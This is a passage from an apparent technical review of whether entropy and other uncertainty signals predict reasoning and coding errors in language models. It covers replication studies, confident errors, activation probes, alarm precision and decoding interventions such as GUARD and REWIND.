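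The differences are also small. Across the committed configurations, the pooled estimate of $\Delta$ was 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.020. One of the clearest cases was Gemma4-31B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the area was 0.43 with the first 256 tokens and 0.37 with the full solution. In most of the committed cases, the interval for $\Delta$ includes zero. A few hundred tokens often predict failure about as well as the whole output, which is the more useful finding for forecasting.

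### Whether the peak marks a commitment

The full solution contains the early window, so a good enough classifier given the full solution would do at least as well as one given only the opening. The area falls after the peak because the features summarise everything generated so far. Suppose wrong solutions have 0.2 nats of extra entropy per token over the first 400 tokens and none afterwards. The difference in mean entropy is then 0.2 nats at token 400 but only 0.04 at token 2,000. The forecast would be best around token 400 even if the model could still have reached the right answer at token 1,900.

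Sampling many continuations from a given token can test whether the model has committed to a wrong answer by that point. If it had committed by token 512, nearly all continuations from there should reach the same wrong answer, while continuations from token 100 should reach a wider range of answers. Thoria and colleagues did not sample continuations from partway through their solutions.

They sampled 15 complete answers per question for three models on GPQA Diamond. Their theory implies that agreement among these answers should be a poor guide to correctness in committed failure, because the model would repeat the same mistake. Agreement was not a poor guide for Gemma4-31B, the committed case. The area was about 0.78 for agreement and about 0.42 for the uncertainty features, much as in the two persistent cases. Adding the uncertainty features to agreement should also have helped most in the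 committed case, but the improvement there was the smallest of the three, at 0.026 compared with 0.035 and 0.045. These differences are uncertain because there were so few failures, but they don't support the idea of an early commitment.

### Whether uncertainty over the answer falls steadily

The features so far describe uncertainty over the next token. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) instead tracked answer entropy, the spread of the final answers a model reaches from one prefix, over the course of a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each problem, and Zhao split it into steps. From the end of each step, the model generated five short continuations, and Zhao computed $H_k$, the entropy of their final answers at step $k$. $H_k$ is 0 nats if all five answers agree, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and 1.61 if all five differ.

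Zhao calls a trajectory monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. In a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems, monotone solutions were correct 68.8% of the time and the others 46.8%. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). Zhao concluded that the shape of the trajectory predicts correctness and the size of the drop does not. Some solutions converge quickly on a wrong answer, which produces a large drop, while a rise in the middle may show that the model has run into trouble.

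The gap persisted on the complete datasets, at 11.5 points on GSM8K and 33.3 on MATH-500. But it varied considerably between runs. Three further runs on 300 GSM8K problems, with different random seeds, gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points.

A trajectory also counts as monotone if all five continuations agree at every step, which keeps the entropy at zero. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between questions that were easy for the model from the start and those that were not. Zhao tried to control for difficulty using the lengths of the question and solution and the agreement among three separately sampled solutions. Monotone solutions still had 2.4 times the odds of being correct. But three samples give only a crude measure of difficulty, and a question looks easy by this measure even when all three give the same wrong answer.

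Using five continuations also makes the trajectory noisy. Suppose the model always has a 90% chance of reaching one answer and a 10% chance of reaching another. All five continuations then agree 59% of the time. From one step to the next, the chance of a rise from zero is at least $0.59 \times 0.41$, or 24%, even though the model's probabilities haven't changed. Longer solutions have more chances to produce such a rise, and they are also more often wrong.

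The most relevant result for early warning comes from Zhao, who found a gap of 16.7 points using only the first two transitions between steps. That is 76% of the 21.9-point gap in the pilot. A system could therefore stop after a few steps and use more computation only on the doubtful solutions.

### A preregistered reproduction

Cochran (2026) registered the hypotheses and analysis plan for *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* before running the main experiments. The study used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and all 500 MATH-500 problems with four models, including the one in Zhao's pilot. Its protocol differed from Zhao's in several ways, including a higher temperature for the original solution and a different rule for splitting it into steps. Cochran also notes that *EDIS*, the study that counted abrupt changes in token entropy, had proposed a score for the instability of an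 entropy trajectory six weeks before Zhao's preprint. That score uses next-token entropy, so it doesn't require sampling continuations at every step.

The table gives Cochran's results for the eight combinations of model and dataset. The gap is the accuracy of monotone solutions minus that of the others.

| Model and dataset | Gap (points) | Correlation of total drop with correctness | AUROC, monotone or not | AUROC, final-step entropy |
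|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 9.6 | −0.02 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 27.5 | 0.41 | 0.569 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 20.7 | 0.03 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.601 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 21.9 | 0.13 | 0.667 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 21.9 | 0.37 | 0.568 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 48.9 | 0.46 | 0.514 | 0.812 |
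| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.502 | 0.786 |

Monotone trajectories were again associated with higher accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy gaps were close to Zhao's on both full datasets, and for the three standard models every 95% interval was above zero. The two gaps for the DeepSeek model, which writes long chains of reasoning, are based on only 17 and 3 monotone solutions. The number of rises was a more consistent signal than whether the trajectory was monotone, and more rises went with lower accuracy in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

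The claim that the total drop is uninformative held only in some settings. Cochran had set in advance a limit of 0.10 on the size of the correlation, and only two combinations of model and dataset met it, both on GSM8K. One was the original model and dataset, the only setting in which Zhao had measured the correlation. On MATH-500, the correlation for the same model was 0.41.

Truncation could have produced this correlation, since a solution cut off before its end may still have high answer entropy and is more likely to be wrong. The 600-token limit truncated 36% of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to MATH-500. Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, which reduced truncation to 3%, and the correlation did not shrink.

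The entropy at the final step alone had a higher AUROC than the monotone flag in all eight combinations. A two-valued flag is at a disadvantage in any ranking because it cannot order the solutions within each group, but the final entropy also had a higher AUROC than the number of rises in seven of the eight. The final entropy $H_N$ also explains the results for the total drop, which is $H_0 - H_N$ and so tends to predict correctness where $H_N$ does.

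Part of this advantage comes from the way Cochran scored correctness. Cochran took the majority answer among five continuations from the last step as the model's answer, and calculated the final entropy from the same five continuations. In a rerun of 100 MATH-500 problems, Cochran compared this scoring with scoring based on the answer in the original solution. Under the second method, the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, still above that of the monotone flag, which stayed at 0.541.

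This result is discouraging for early prediction of errors, because the final entropy is available only when the reasoning is essentially over. If that entropy is the most informative part of the trajectory, the method mainly checks a nearly finished solution.

Zhao's early-stopping result did not replicate for the original model either. The first two transitions recovered 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. Cochran states that no combination of model and dataset reached Zhao's 76%, but the study's figures include one at 85%, for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. The median trajectory there had three points, so the first two transitions were often the whole trajectory. These percentages warrant some caution because a truncated trajectory has fewer chances to rise, so more solutions count as monotone. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the monotone share was 38.5% after two transitions and 14.6% for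 the full trajectories.

### Whether the opening already contains the error

The main objection to forecasting from the opening is that the opening may already contain the error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that most failures in long mathematical solutions begin in the first 30%. In a 1,500-token solution, that is the first 450 tokens, so a 512-token window would often include the first mistake.

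Detecting errors that the model has already made can produce a respectable score. Suppose that 60% of wrong solutions already contain the error by the end of the window. If the features separate these from correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.8 and carry no information about the other 40%, the overall AUROC is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68.$$

This would look like a moderately good forecast, although it anticipates nothing.

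The problem is worse for short solutions. Thoria and colleagues place the commitment point of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K at 512 tokens, but Zhao found that another model's solutions to these problems averaged 235 tokens. If Llama's solutions are similar in length, the window usually contains the entire solution. Zhao's early trajectory is not very early either, because measuring two transitions requires the answer entropy after each of the first three steps, and the average solution had about five steps.

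In Cochran's results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the accuracy gap was 1.7 points with one transition, 6.0 with two, 14.2 with three and 27.5 with the full trajectory. If the opening carried an advance warning, much of the gap should have been there from the start. The gap would grow with each step if answer entropy rises when a mistake occurs, because more solutions contain a mistake by each later step. But it could also grow this way if a weak warning strengthened gradually, so these figures are not enough to tell whether entropy anticipates errors or only accompanies them.

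None of these studies marks where the errors begin. Thoria and colleagues and Cochran use only the final answer as a label, and Zhao notes that labels for individual steps were not available. To answer the objection, researchers would have to find the error onset $d$ in every solution and leave out those with an onset inside the window. The test is then whether

$$P(\text{wrong answer} \mid U_{1:T},\, d > T,\, Z) \neq P(\text{wrong answer} \mid d > T,\, Z),$$

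where $U_{1:T}$ stands for the uncertainty features of the first $T$ tokens, and $Z$ includes the difficulty of the question. A correct solution without any error counts as having $d > T$. The score from the prompt alone belongs in $Z$, because the opening may only repeat what the question had already revealed. A comparison of right and wrong solutions to the same question would remove difficulty more completely.

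This test needs a large sample. If a model gets 200 of 500 problems wrong and 60% of those solutions contain an error by token $T$, excluding that 60% leaves only 80 failures. A shorter window keeps more failures but leaves less text for computing the features.

An opening without a false statement can also contain a choice that leads to the wrong answer, such as the word "total" in the tank example. If half of the rollouts from the end of the window still reach the right answer, high uncertainty in the opening came before the failure was settled. If almost none do, the model had probably gone wrong before the window ended, or could never have solved the problem.

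## Confident errors and harmless uncertainty

The forecasts described so far work only if a model tends to be uncertain when it goes wrong and confident when it does not. But a model can make confident errors, which occur when the next-token distribution is concentrated on a few tokens. These errors limit how many mistakes an entropy alarm can catch. A model can also be highly uncertain at a token where all the likely choices are acceptable, and this harmless uncertainty causes false alarms.

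### Programs that fail with high confidence

Code is useful for studying this question because running a program shows whether it works. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) had four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder) write Python programs. The tasks came from three collections with test suites: HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks and MBPP+ has 378, mostly short functions. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that make more use of software libraries.

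On the two smaller collections, they compared 17 scores computed during or after generation, including entropy, agreement among repeated samples and a judge model's verdict. The best score for each pair of model and collection had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. These figures are optimistic because the best score was chosen on the same data used to measure its AUROC. Mean token entropy had an AUROC between 0.524 and 0.639.

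In one example, the task requires comparing every pair of elements in a list, but the failing program compares only neighbouring elements. Its average token probability was similar to that of a correct program for the same task. Every line of the failing program is ordinary code, so no single token has to be improbable.

Average token probability was above 0.9 for most groups of passing and failing programs on these two collections. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, it was 0.962 in passing programs and 0.956 in failing ones. That gap is almost half a standard deviation because the values vary so little between programs. If the values were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.63, so the two groups differ but overlap heavily.

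An average could hide a short burst of uncertainty at the mistake, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also averaged the least probable 10% of tokens in each program. For OpenCoder on MBPP+, this average was 0.550 in passing programs and 0.542 in failing ones. They did not mark where the errors begin, but a strong burst of uncertainty before or at the error should have lowered the average for failing programs by more than 0.008.

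On BigCodeBench, the relation between confidence and correctness reversed for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. None of the 10% of programs in which each model was most confident passed the tests. At their overall pass rates of 6.5% and 8.2%, a random tenth would contain about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder. But on MBPP+, selecting CodeLlama's most confident tenth raised accuracy from 46.0% to 65.8%. A subgroup of unusual failures might explain the reversal, such as programs that repeat themselves and are therefore highly predictable. CodeLlama's failing programs did vary much more than its passing ones in the probability of their least likely tokens, with standard deviations of 0.204 and 0.094. The study does not separate these unusual failures from plausible programs with a logical mistake.

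Instruction tuning made the models more confident in failing code. In OpenCoder's failing programs for MBPP+, mean entropy fell from 0.475 before tuning to 0.240 after it. But the AUROC of entropy barely changed, from 0.492 to 0.524, because entropy fell by a similar amount in the passing programs. DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC rose from 0.442 to 0.567, even though the model also became more confident in its failing programs. An entropy threshold set before tuning can therefore become useless afterward, even if entropy still ranks programs at least as well as before.

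### Wrong answers from models that can answer correctly

A model may be confidently wrong because it never learned the fact, but there are other causes. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model got right in one greedy answer and five random samples. They then put a short text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong.

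The threshold for certainty was the one that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. For the base version of Mistral-7B, with the child's request, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% were above 0.9. The 0.5 threshold is a weak standard of certainty, since a top probability of 0.5 still means an entropy of at least 0.69 nats. The cases above 0.9 are better examples of confident errors.

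These errors do not look like random noise. Simhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different introduction, about two students named Alice and Bob, and measured how far the two sets of confident errors overlapped. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions in either set were in both, compared with 8% for random subsets of the wrong answers. But the second introduction describes Bob as the weaker student and recommends guessing, so a model that gives a wrong answer may be predicting what Bob would write. The child's request doesn't have this problem.

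Because the selection requires that the model can answer correctly, it excludes misconceptions by design. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), sorts wrong answers by whether the model can give the right answer to a direct prompt and whether it is confident in the wrong one. To check the sorting, they altered the models' internal activations to encourage correct answers. This corrected up to 22% of errors on questions the models could answer, but less than 8% on questions they could not. In their experiments, the share of confident errors on questions the models could answer ranged from 9% to 43%.

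### Why entropy misses a firm misconception

Entropy depends on how probability is divided among the alternatives, and the truth of those alternatives does not enter the formula. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 and "Canberra" 0.02. The entropy is

$$-0.98\log 0.98 - 0.02\log 0.02 \approx 0.10 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a high probability and the right answer a low one. Swapping the two probabilities would make the model almost always right but leave the entropy unchanged. Entropy measures how much the possible continuations disagree, so it is very low when nearly all of them share a misconception. Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some confident errors, because answers with a probability of 0.98 would still be wrong one time in fifty.

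Sampling more answers does not solve this. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They call an error self-consistent if all 15 have the same meaning as the original. They tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely probability spreads across the groups. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

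Much of this drop follows from the definition. If semantic entropy is zero for every error and for a share $c$ of the correct answers, the errors tie with that share and rank below the rest, so the AUROC is $c/2$, which cannot exceed 0.5. The definition does not directly fix token probability, so the fall in its AUROC from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63 is more informative.

On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. These confident errors therefore made up a growing share of all mistakes.

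A firm misconception also has no fork. If nearly every rollout from the question ends in "Sydney", the chance of success is close to zero from the start and cannot fall much when the model writes the word, so an alarm that watches for a change during generation has almost no change to detect. Thoria and colleagues describe committed failures that differ from this, because the model commits partway through the solution.

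### Probes compared with output signals

A probe trained on a model's internal activations might still detect such errors, since the activations contain more information than the probabilities computed from them. In tests by Tan and colleagues, probes trained and tested on the same dataset detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a probe on a second model that processed the same answers raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93. Different models often make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

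In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compared probes with output signals on errors they had planted. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one earlier result with a wrong number, such as one ten times too large, from which the later steps followed. A linear probe on the model's activations had to distinguish these corrupted contexts from clean ones.

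They tested six signals from the model's next response on the same task: its highest entropy, its mean entropy, the mean entropy of its first 20 tokens, the lowest top-token probability, the average gap between the two most likely tokens, and the mean surprisal. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the planted error and, in the last column, for predicting whether the error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one.

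| Model | Probe, detection | Best output signal, detection | Probe, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The comparison favours the probe because the probe uses activations from the context that contains the wrong number, whereas the six signals cover only the text generated afterwards. The six do not include the surprisal of the wrong number itself, which could have revealed the error. The highest entropy also has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both Llama models on both tasks, as it would if its recorded value never varied.

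Part of the probe's success may not depend on the model's computation. Goel and colleagues averaged the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them, and a probe on this average had an AUROC of about 0.91. The probe could therefore predict much of the answer from the numbers and words in the context alone.

The results in the last column are close to chance, but they rest on few cases. The study has 258 outputs per model, covering 86 problems in each of three conditions. Without a planted error, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, and only those could turn from right to wrong. If ten of the 86 did, chance alone would produce AUROCs anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.69. The experiment shows that a probe can detect a wrong number in the context, but it is too small to show that probes cannot predict the consequences.

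### Earlier detection or only better detection

In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the error is already in the context before any measurement. The probe detects the error better than the output signals do, but only after it has occurred.

Errors that a model makes by itself are a fairer test of timing. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the activations at the first reasoning step predicted final success with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as high as the 0.800 at the end of the solution. This may not be an early warning, because a probe could reach that score by recognising hard questions, and the first step might already contain the error.

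Problem difficulty could plausibly explain why probes predict errors. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested probes on logic problems before the model had written its answer. On data unlike their training data, all the probes did worse than a baseline that used four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe scored below a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs of one evaluation.

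Researchers can check in several ways whether a probe has only learned which questions are hard. Goel and colleagues used every problem both with and without a planted error, so difficulty was the same in both conditions. They also held out whole problems from training, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, and tested the probe on types of error it had not encountered, where the AUROC stayed above 0.91. These checks rule out difficulty as the explanation for detection, though they don't remove every clue in the text.

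Natural errors don't come in such pairs. The closest equivalent is to sample several answers to the same question and rank the right and wrong ones only against each other, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does with programs that pass or fail. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses a coarser control. It groups questions by how many of three other models solved them and compares questions only within each group, but a question that is easy for those models may be hard for the one being tested.

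*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a further control, a classifier trained on features of the prompt such as its length, subject and keywords. The probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a probe of the model's activations with two text-only predictors, one simple and one strong. On 599 new logic questions, simple features of the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance, and adding the activations raised it by 0.243. But a separate language model trained to predict correctness from the visible text reached 0.770, level with the probe. The activations still carried some signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question, so difficulty does not explain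 all of the signal. A check of 20 of these 48-token openings found none that stated an answer, but an opening could still contain a mistake.

There is thus good evidence that a model's activations predict some kinds of error more accurately than its output probabilities do. To show that they also predict errors earlier, a study would have to identify where errors begin in natural outputs and measure both the probe and the entropy at the same tokens before each error.

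### High entropy at harmless words

Entropy also rises where nothing is wrong. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) found that the tokens with the highest average entropy in solutions to the SVAMP word problems were words such as "For", "Given" and "Since". The researchers interpret these as points where the model chooses between lines of reasoning.

A simpler explanation, suggested by the capital letters, is that these words begin sentences. In the tank problem, a model could write "Given that the tank holds 240 litres", "Since the tank holds 240 litres" or "For a tank of 240 litres", and then do the same calculation. If the three openings were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.10 nats, or 1.58 bits, even if all three led to the right answer. The researchers did not label these tokens as correct or wrong, or test whether replacing one changes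 the result, so we cannot tell from the list of words which explanation is right.

In longer reasoning, hedges and calls to check are also common where entropy is high. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, examined solutions to MATH-500 by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They took the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each solution and kept the stretches where these tokens clustered. The most frequent words in those stretches included "maybe", "perhaps", "seems", "wait" and "check".

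A cut-off of 5% per solution marks some tokens as uncertain in every solution, right or wrong. Since the model solved 92.8% of the problems, most of these tokens probably belonged to correct solutions. The researchers also cut each solution at its last uncertain stretch and had the model answer from what remained. This removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the model spent much of that text checking work that was already good enough. Cutting at the fourth-last stretch lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, so the text after earlier uncertain stretches often mattered.

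Such words can also begin the recovery from a mistake, as "But wait" did in the solution Ko and colleagues examined. Stopping generation there would have prevented the recovery.

### How many alarms are right

Harmless uncertainty matters so much because error onsets are rare. Suppose that 1% of tokens are error onsets, and that an alarm catches 60% of them while also flagging 10% of all other tokens. In 10,000 tokens there are 100 onsets, of which the alarm catches 60. It also flags 990 of the other 9,900 tokens. The share of alarms that are correct is

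$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.1} = \frac{60}{1{,}050} \approx 5.7\%.$$

About 94% of the alarms are false, even though the alarm is a decent classifier by the usual standard, AUROC. For an alarm that is either on or off, the AUROC is $(1 + 0.6 - 0.1)/2$, or 0.75, not far below the value of about 0.8 that Snel and Oh found for entropy at the first false token. Unlike AUROC, the share of correct alarms depends on how rare errors are. With one onset per 1,000 tokens, a plausible rate for long solutions, only 0.6% of the alarms would be correct. At the original rate of 1%, half the alarms would be correct if the alarm flagged only about 0.6% of the harmless tokens and still caught 60% of the onsets.

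Under these assumptions, a system that stops generation at every alarm would be nearly useless. If alarms at different tokens are independent, a correct passage of 20 tokens has an 88% chance of triggering at least one, and a correct passage of 100 tokens almost certainly will. Real alarms tend to cluster, so the actual figures would be somewhat lower, but the system would still cut off most long correct answers.

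The same alarm could usefully trigger a check. Checking every token would require 10,000 checks to find 100 onsets, or 100 per onset. Checking only the flagged tokens would require 1,050 checks to find 60 onsets, or 17.5 per onset. This is worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than the effort of 17.5 checks, assuming the checks make no mistakes.

If each check requires generating 20 extra tokens, however, the 1,050 checks add 21,000 tokens to an output of 10,000. The checks would add only 10.5% to the computation if each took as much as generating one token.

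A check can also improve on the alarm's low precision. Suppose it rejects 90% of the flagged onsets and 5% of the flagged harmless tokens. It then rejects 54 of the 60 onsets and about 50 of the 990 harmless tokens, so about 52% of its rejections are correct. This assumes that the check succeeds equally often on every kind of error. If the same model does the checking, it may repeat a misconception that produced the error, which is a reason to use a calculator, a test suite or a second model instead. Even a perfect check would miss the 40 onsets that raised no alarm, which are likely to include confident errors.

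## Whether acting on high uncertainty prevents errors

A system can respond to high uncertainty by changing how the model continues, not just by running a check. If uncertainty rises early enough, this should prevent some errors. But a successful correction does not prove that uncertainty rose before the error. A system that deletes and regenerates the last 50 tokens can repair an error made 30 tokens earlier, even if uncertainty rose only after the error.

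Extra attempts can rescue failing solutions whether high entropy or a timer triggers them. To attribute an improvement to the uncertainty signal, researchers need a control that intervenes equally often and with the same amount of compute, but at random or evenly spaced positions.

### New branches at the start of a step

Zhu and colleagues, who found a peak in entropy in the first invalid segment of a solution, built a system called GUARD to act on it. GUARD follows a single solution and can intervene only where a new step begins:

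1. After a blank line or similar break, it compares the entropy of the next token with the entropies of all earlier tokens in the solution. It intervenes if the new value is above their 90th percentile.
2. It generates three continuations of up to 200 tokens from the same prefix. One uses greedy decoding, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:".
3. It keeps the continuation with the lowest mean entropy, discards the other two and resumes.

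At token 1,001, GUARD's threshold is the entropy value that 100 of the first 1,000 tokens exceeded. Because the threshold is computed from the solution itself, a hard problem that raises entropy evenly throughout does not trigger more interventions per step. However, GUARD compares the first token of a step with tokens from all positions. First tokens often have high entropy for harmless reasons, so GUARD may intervene at many ordinary steps.

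GUARD acts before the model writes the first token of the step, so it can prevent a false statement later in that step. It never deletes earlier text, so if the prefix already contains an error, one of the branches has to correct it.

In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly calculates a wavelength of 4.49 cm, and entropy spikes as it starts generating text that questions the result. The unassisted model then rejects the correct value and never recovers, while the "Wait," branch confirms it. The spike preceded the failure here, but an example chosen as an illustration can't show how often that happens.

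Choosing the branch with the lowest entropy can also favour a confident error. In another example, the text generated after the intervention gives the product of 6,084 and 1,269 as 7,718,596, which is 2,000 too low, although the final answer is correct.

Average accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rose for all three reasoning models:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with GUARD | Tokens alone | Tokens with GUARD |
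|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% | 45.0% | 6,600 | 7,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 59.8% | 6,000 | 6,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% | 71.3% | 6,600 | 7,500 |

These averages give a competition with 30 problems the same weight as a set of 500 problems. The 7B model went from solving 10 of the 30 AIME24 problems to solving 18, and that increase accounts for 3.3 of the 8.5 points gained.

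Much of the improvement may also come from a rule that does not use entropy. Once a solution has used 80% of its 10,000-token limit, GUARD stops branching and ends the reasoning as soon as the model is about to write "Wait". Without this rule, GUARD raised the 7B model's accuracy by only 1.7 points, to 53.0%, and used about a third more tokens than the unassisted model. This small gain may understate the value of branching, because longer solutions are more likely to hit the limit before giving an answer. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rule without branching, so we can't tell how much it contributes by itself.

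The other ablations each removed one branch or changed the threshold. Accuracy for the 7B model was 54.3% without the greedy branch, 57.1% without the "Wait," branch, and 55.4% without the "Let me reconsider:" branch. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile, which makes GUARD intervene less often, lowered accuracy to 54.8%. Lowering it to the 85th gave 58.0%. The researchers chose the best settings on the same benchmarks they reported, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

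Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give better support for branching because the model's solutions are normally much shorter than 8,000 tokens, so the late-stage rule should rarely matter. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 19.6% with greedy decoding, 21.1% with a majority vote among four samples, and 26.7% with GUARD.

### Returning to an earlier point in the draft

Ding and colleagues' REWIND system repairs text that the model has already written. It finds the token with the highest entropy and searches up to five tokens back for the sharpest rise in entropy. It then moves back to just after the nearest punctuation mark or line break, if there is one within ten tokens, and regenerates everything from there. A score based on the probabilities of the old and new text determines the chance that REWIND accepts the replacement.

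If entropy peaks at token 60, REWIND can start regenerating from as early as token 46. It can therefore remove a false statement at token 55, but an error at token 40 would stay in the prefix. REWIND thus acts after an error has occurred, by returning to a position before it. In one published example, the draft placed a point on the wrong side of a triangle, and the regenerated text placed it on the correct side.

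REWIND builds a solution in up to 16 blocks and can revise the draft after each one, so a revision can prevent a wrong final answer even when it comes after the first false statement. Halo, which restarts a solution from a summary, could also prevent a wrong final answer without any early warning.

REWIND makes most of its revisions at random positions, without using entropy. In each block, it first tries ten random cuts, a method called Power Sampling, and then one cut guided by entropy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 66.8% with ordinary low-temperature sampling, 72.6% with the random cuts and 77.6% with the guided cut added. The random cuts supplied more than half of the total gain. They also used most of the extra tokens: Power Sampling alone required 8.84 times as many tokens as a single solution, and the full system required 9.26 times as many.

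Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, REWIND scored 0.51 to 10.00 points higher than the random-cut method. The largest gain was on AIME2025, where ten points is three of the 30 problems. On MATH500, REWIND correctly answered an average of 46 problems that the random-cut method got wrong, and missed 21 that the random-cut method got right.

Ding and colleagues also inspected the remaining failures on MATH500. In 7.6% of all problems, the model was confidently wrong without a clear spike in entropy. In another 14.8%, the solution contained a spike, but regenerating the text did not produce the right answer. The benchmarks have no labels for where the first error occurs, so a successful repair doesn't show whether the spike was close to the mistake.

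### A second attempt after the answer

Intervening after a model has finished answering can show whether uncertainty identifies the answers worth revisiting, but not whether the uncertainty came before the error. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides vehicles to free a trapped car. They then prompted the model again, adding the instruction "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

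On MATH-500, accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%, over 320,000 pairs of answers. There are so many pairs because the same 500 mathematics problems were tested at many stages of training and several temperatures. Accuracy rose by 0.45 points on the crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved.

Sampling again without the instruction would on average leave accuracy unchanged, so chance alone doesn't explain the gain in mathematics. But this comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from the instruction's meaning or from any extra reasoning it produces.

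To test the role of uncertainty, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro split the first answers by mean entropy into the highest 20% and the other 80%. They report larger gains from reconsideration in the high-entropy group. That group probably has more wrong answers, however, which leaves more room for improvement. In mathematics, the second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, or about 23% of each kind. If these rates don't depend on entropy, a group with an initial accuracy $a$ gains

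$$0.233(1-a) - 0.228a.$$

If accuracy were 15% in the high-entropy group and 36.5% in the rest (consistent with the overall 32.2%), the gains would be about 16.4 and 6.5 points, even though no error was easier to correct at high entropy. The gain can therefore be larger at high entropy simply because high entropy accompanies wrong answers.

Strategy changes that the model made by itself did not help. In mathematics, 14.4% of answers containing such a change were correct, compared with 32.7% of the others. In the high-entropy group, answers with a change were still less accurate, but the gap was smaller, at 7.4 points. The model may change strategy more often on problems it is failing, so these figures don't show that the changes caused the errors.

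### Narrowing the choice before a token

A system can also prevent an error at the token where it would start. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues) adjusts the top-p sampling threshold at every position. It restricts sampling to the most probable tokens when the estimated risk of a false token is high, and allows more variety when the risk is low.

The method estimates how much of the entropy comes from the model's limitations. Larger models in the same family tend to have lower entropy. If entropy would keep falling with model size, the next token probably depends on a fact that the current model hasn't learned well. If entropy would stay level, the text probably allows many acceptable continuations.

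Chang and colleagues trained a small model of 70 million parameters to predict this curve from the prefix and extrapolate it to an infinitely large model. The residual entropy $d$ is the predicted entropy of the current model minus the extrapolated value. The sampling threshold is

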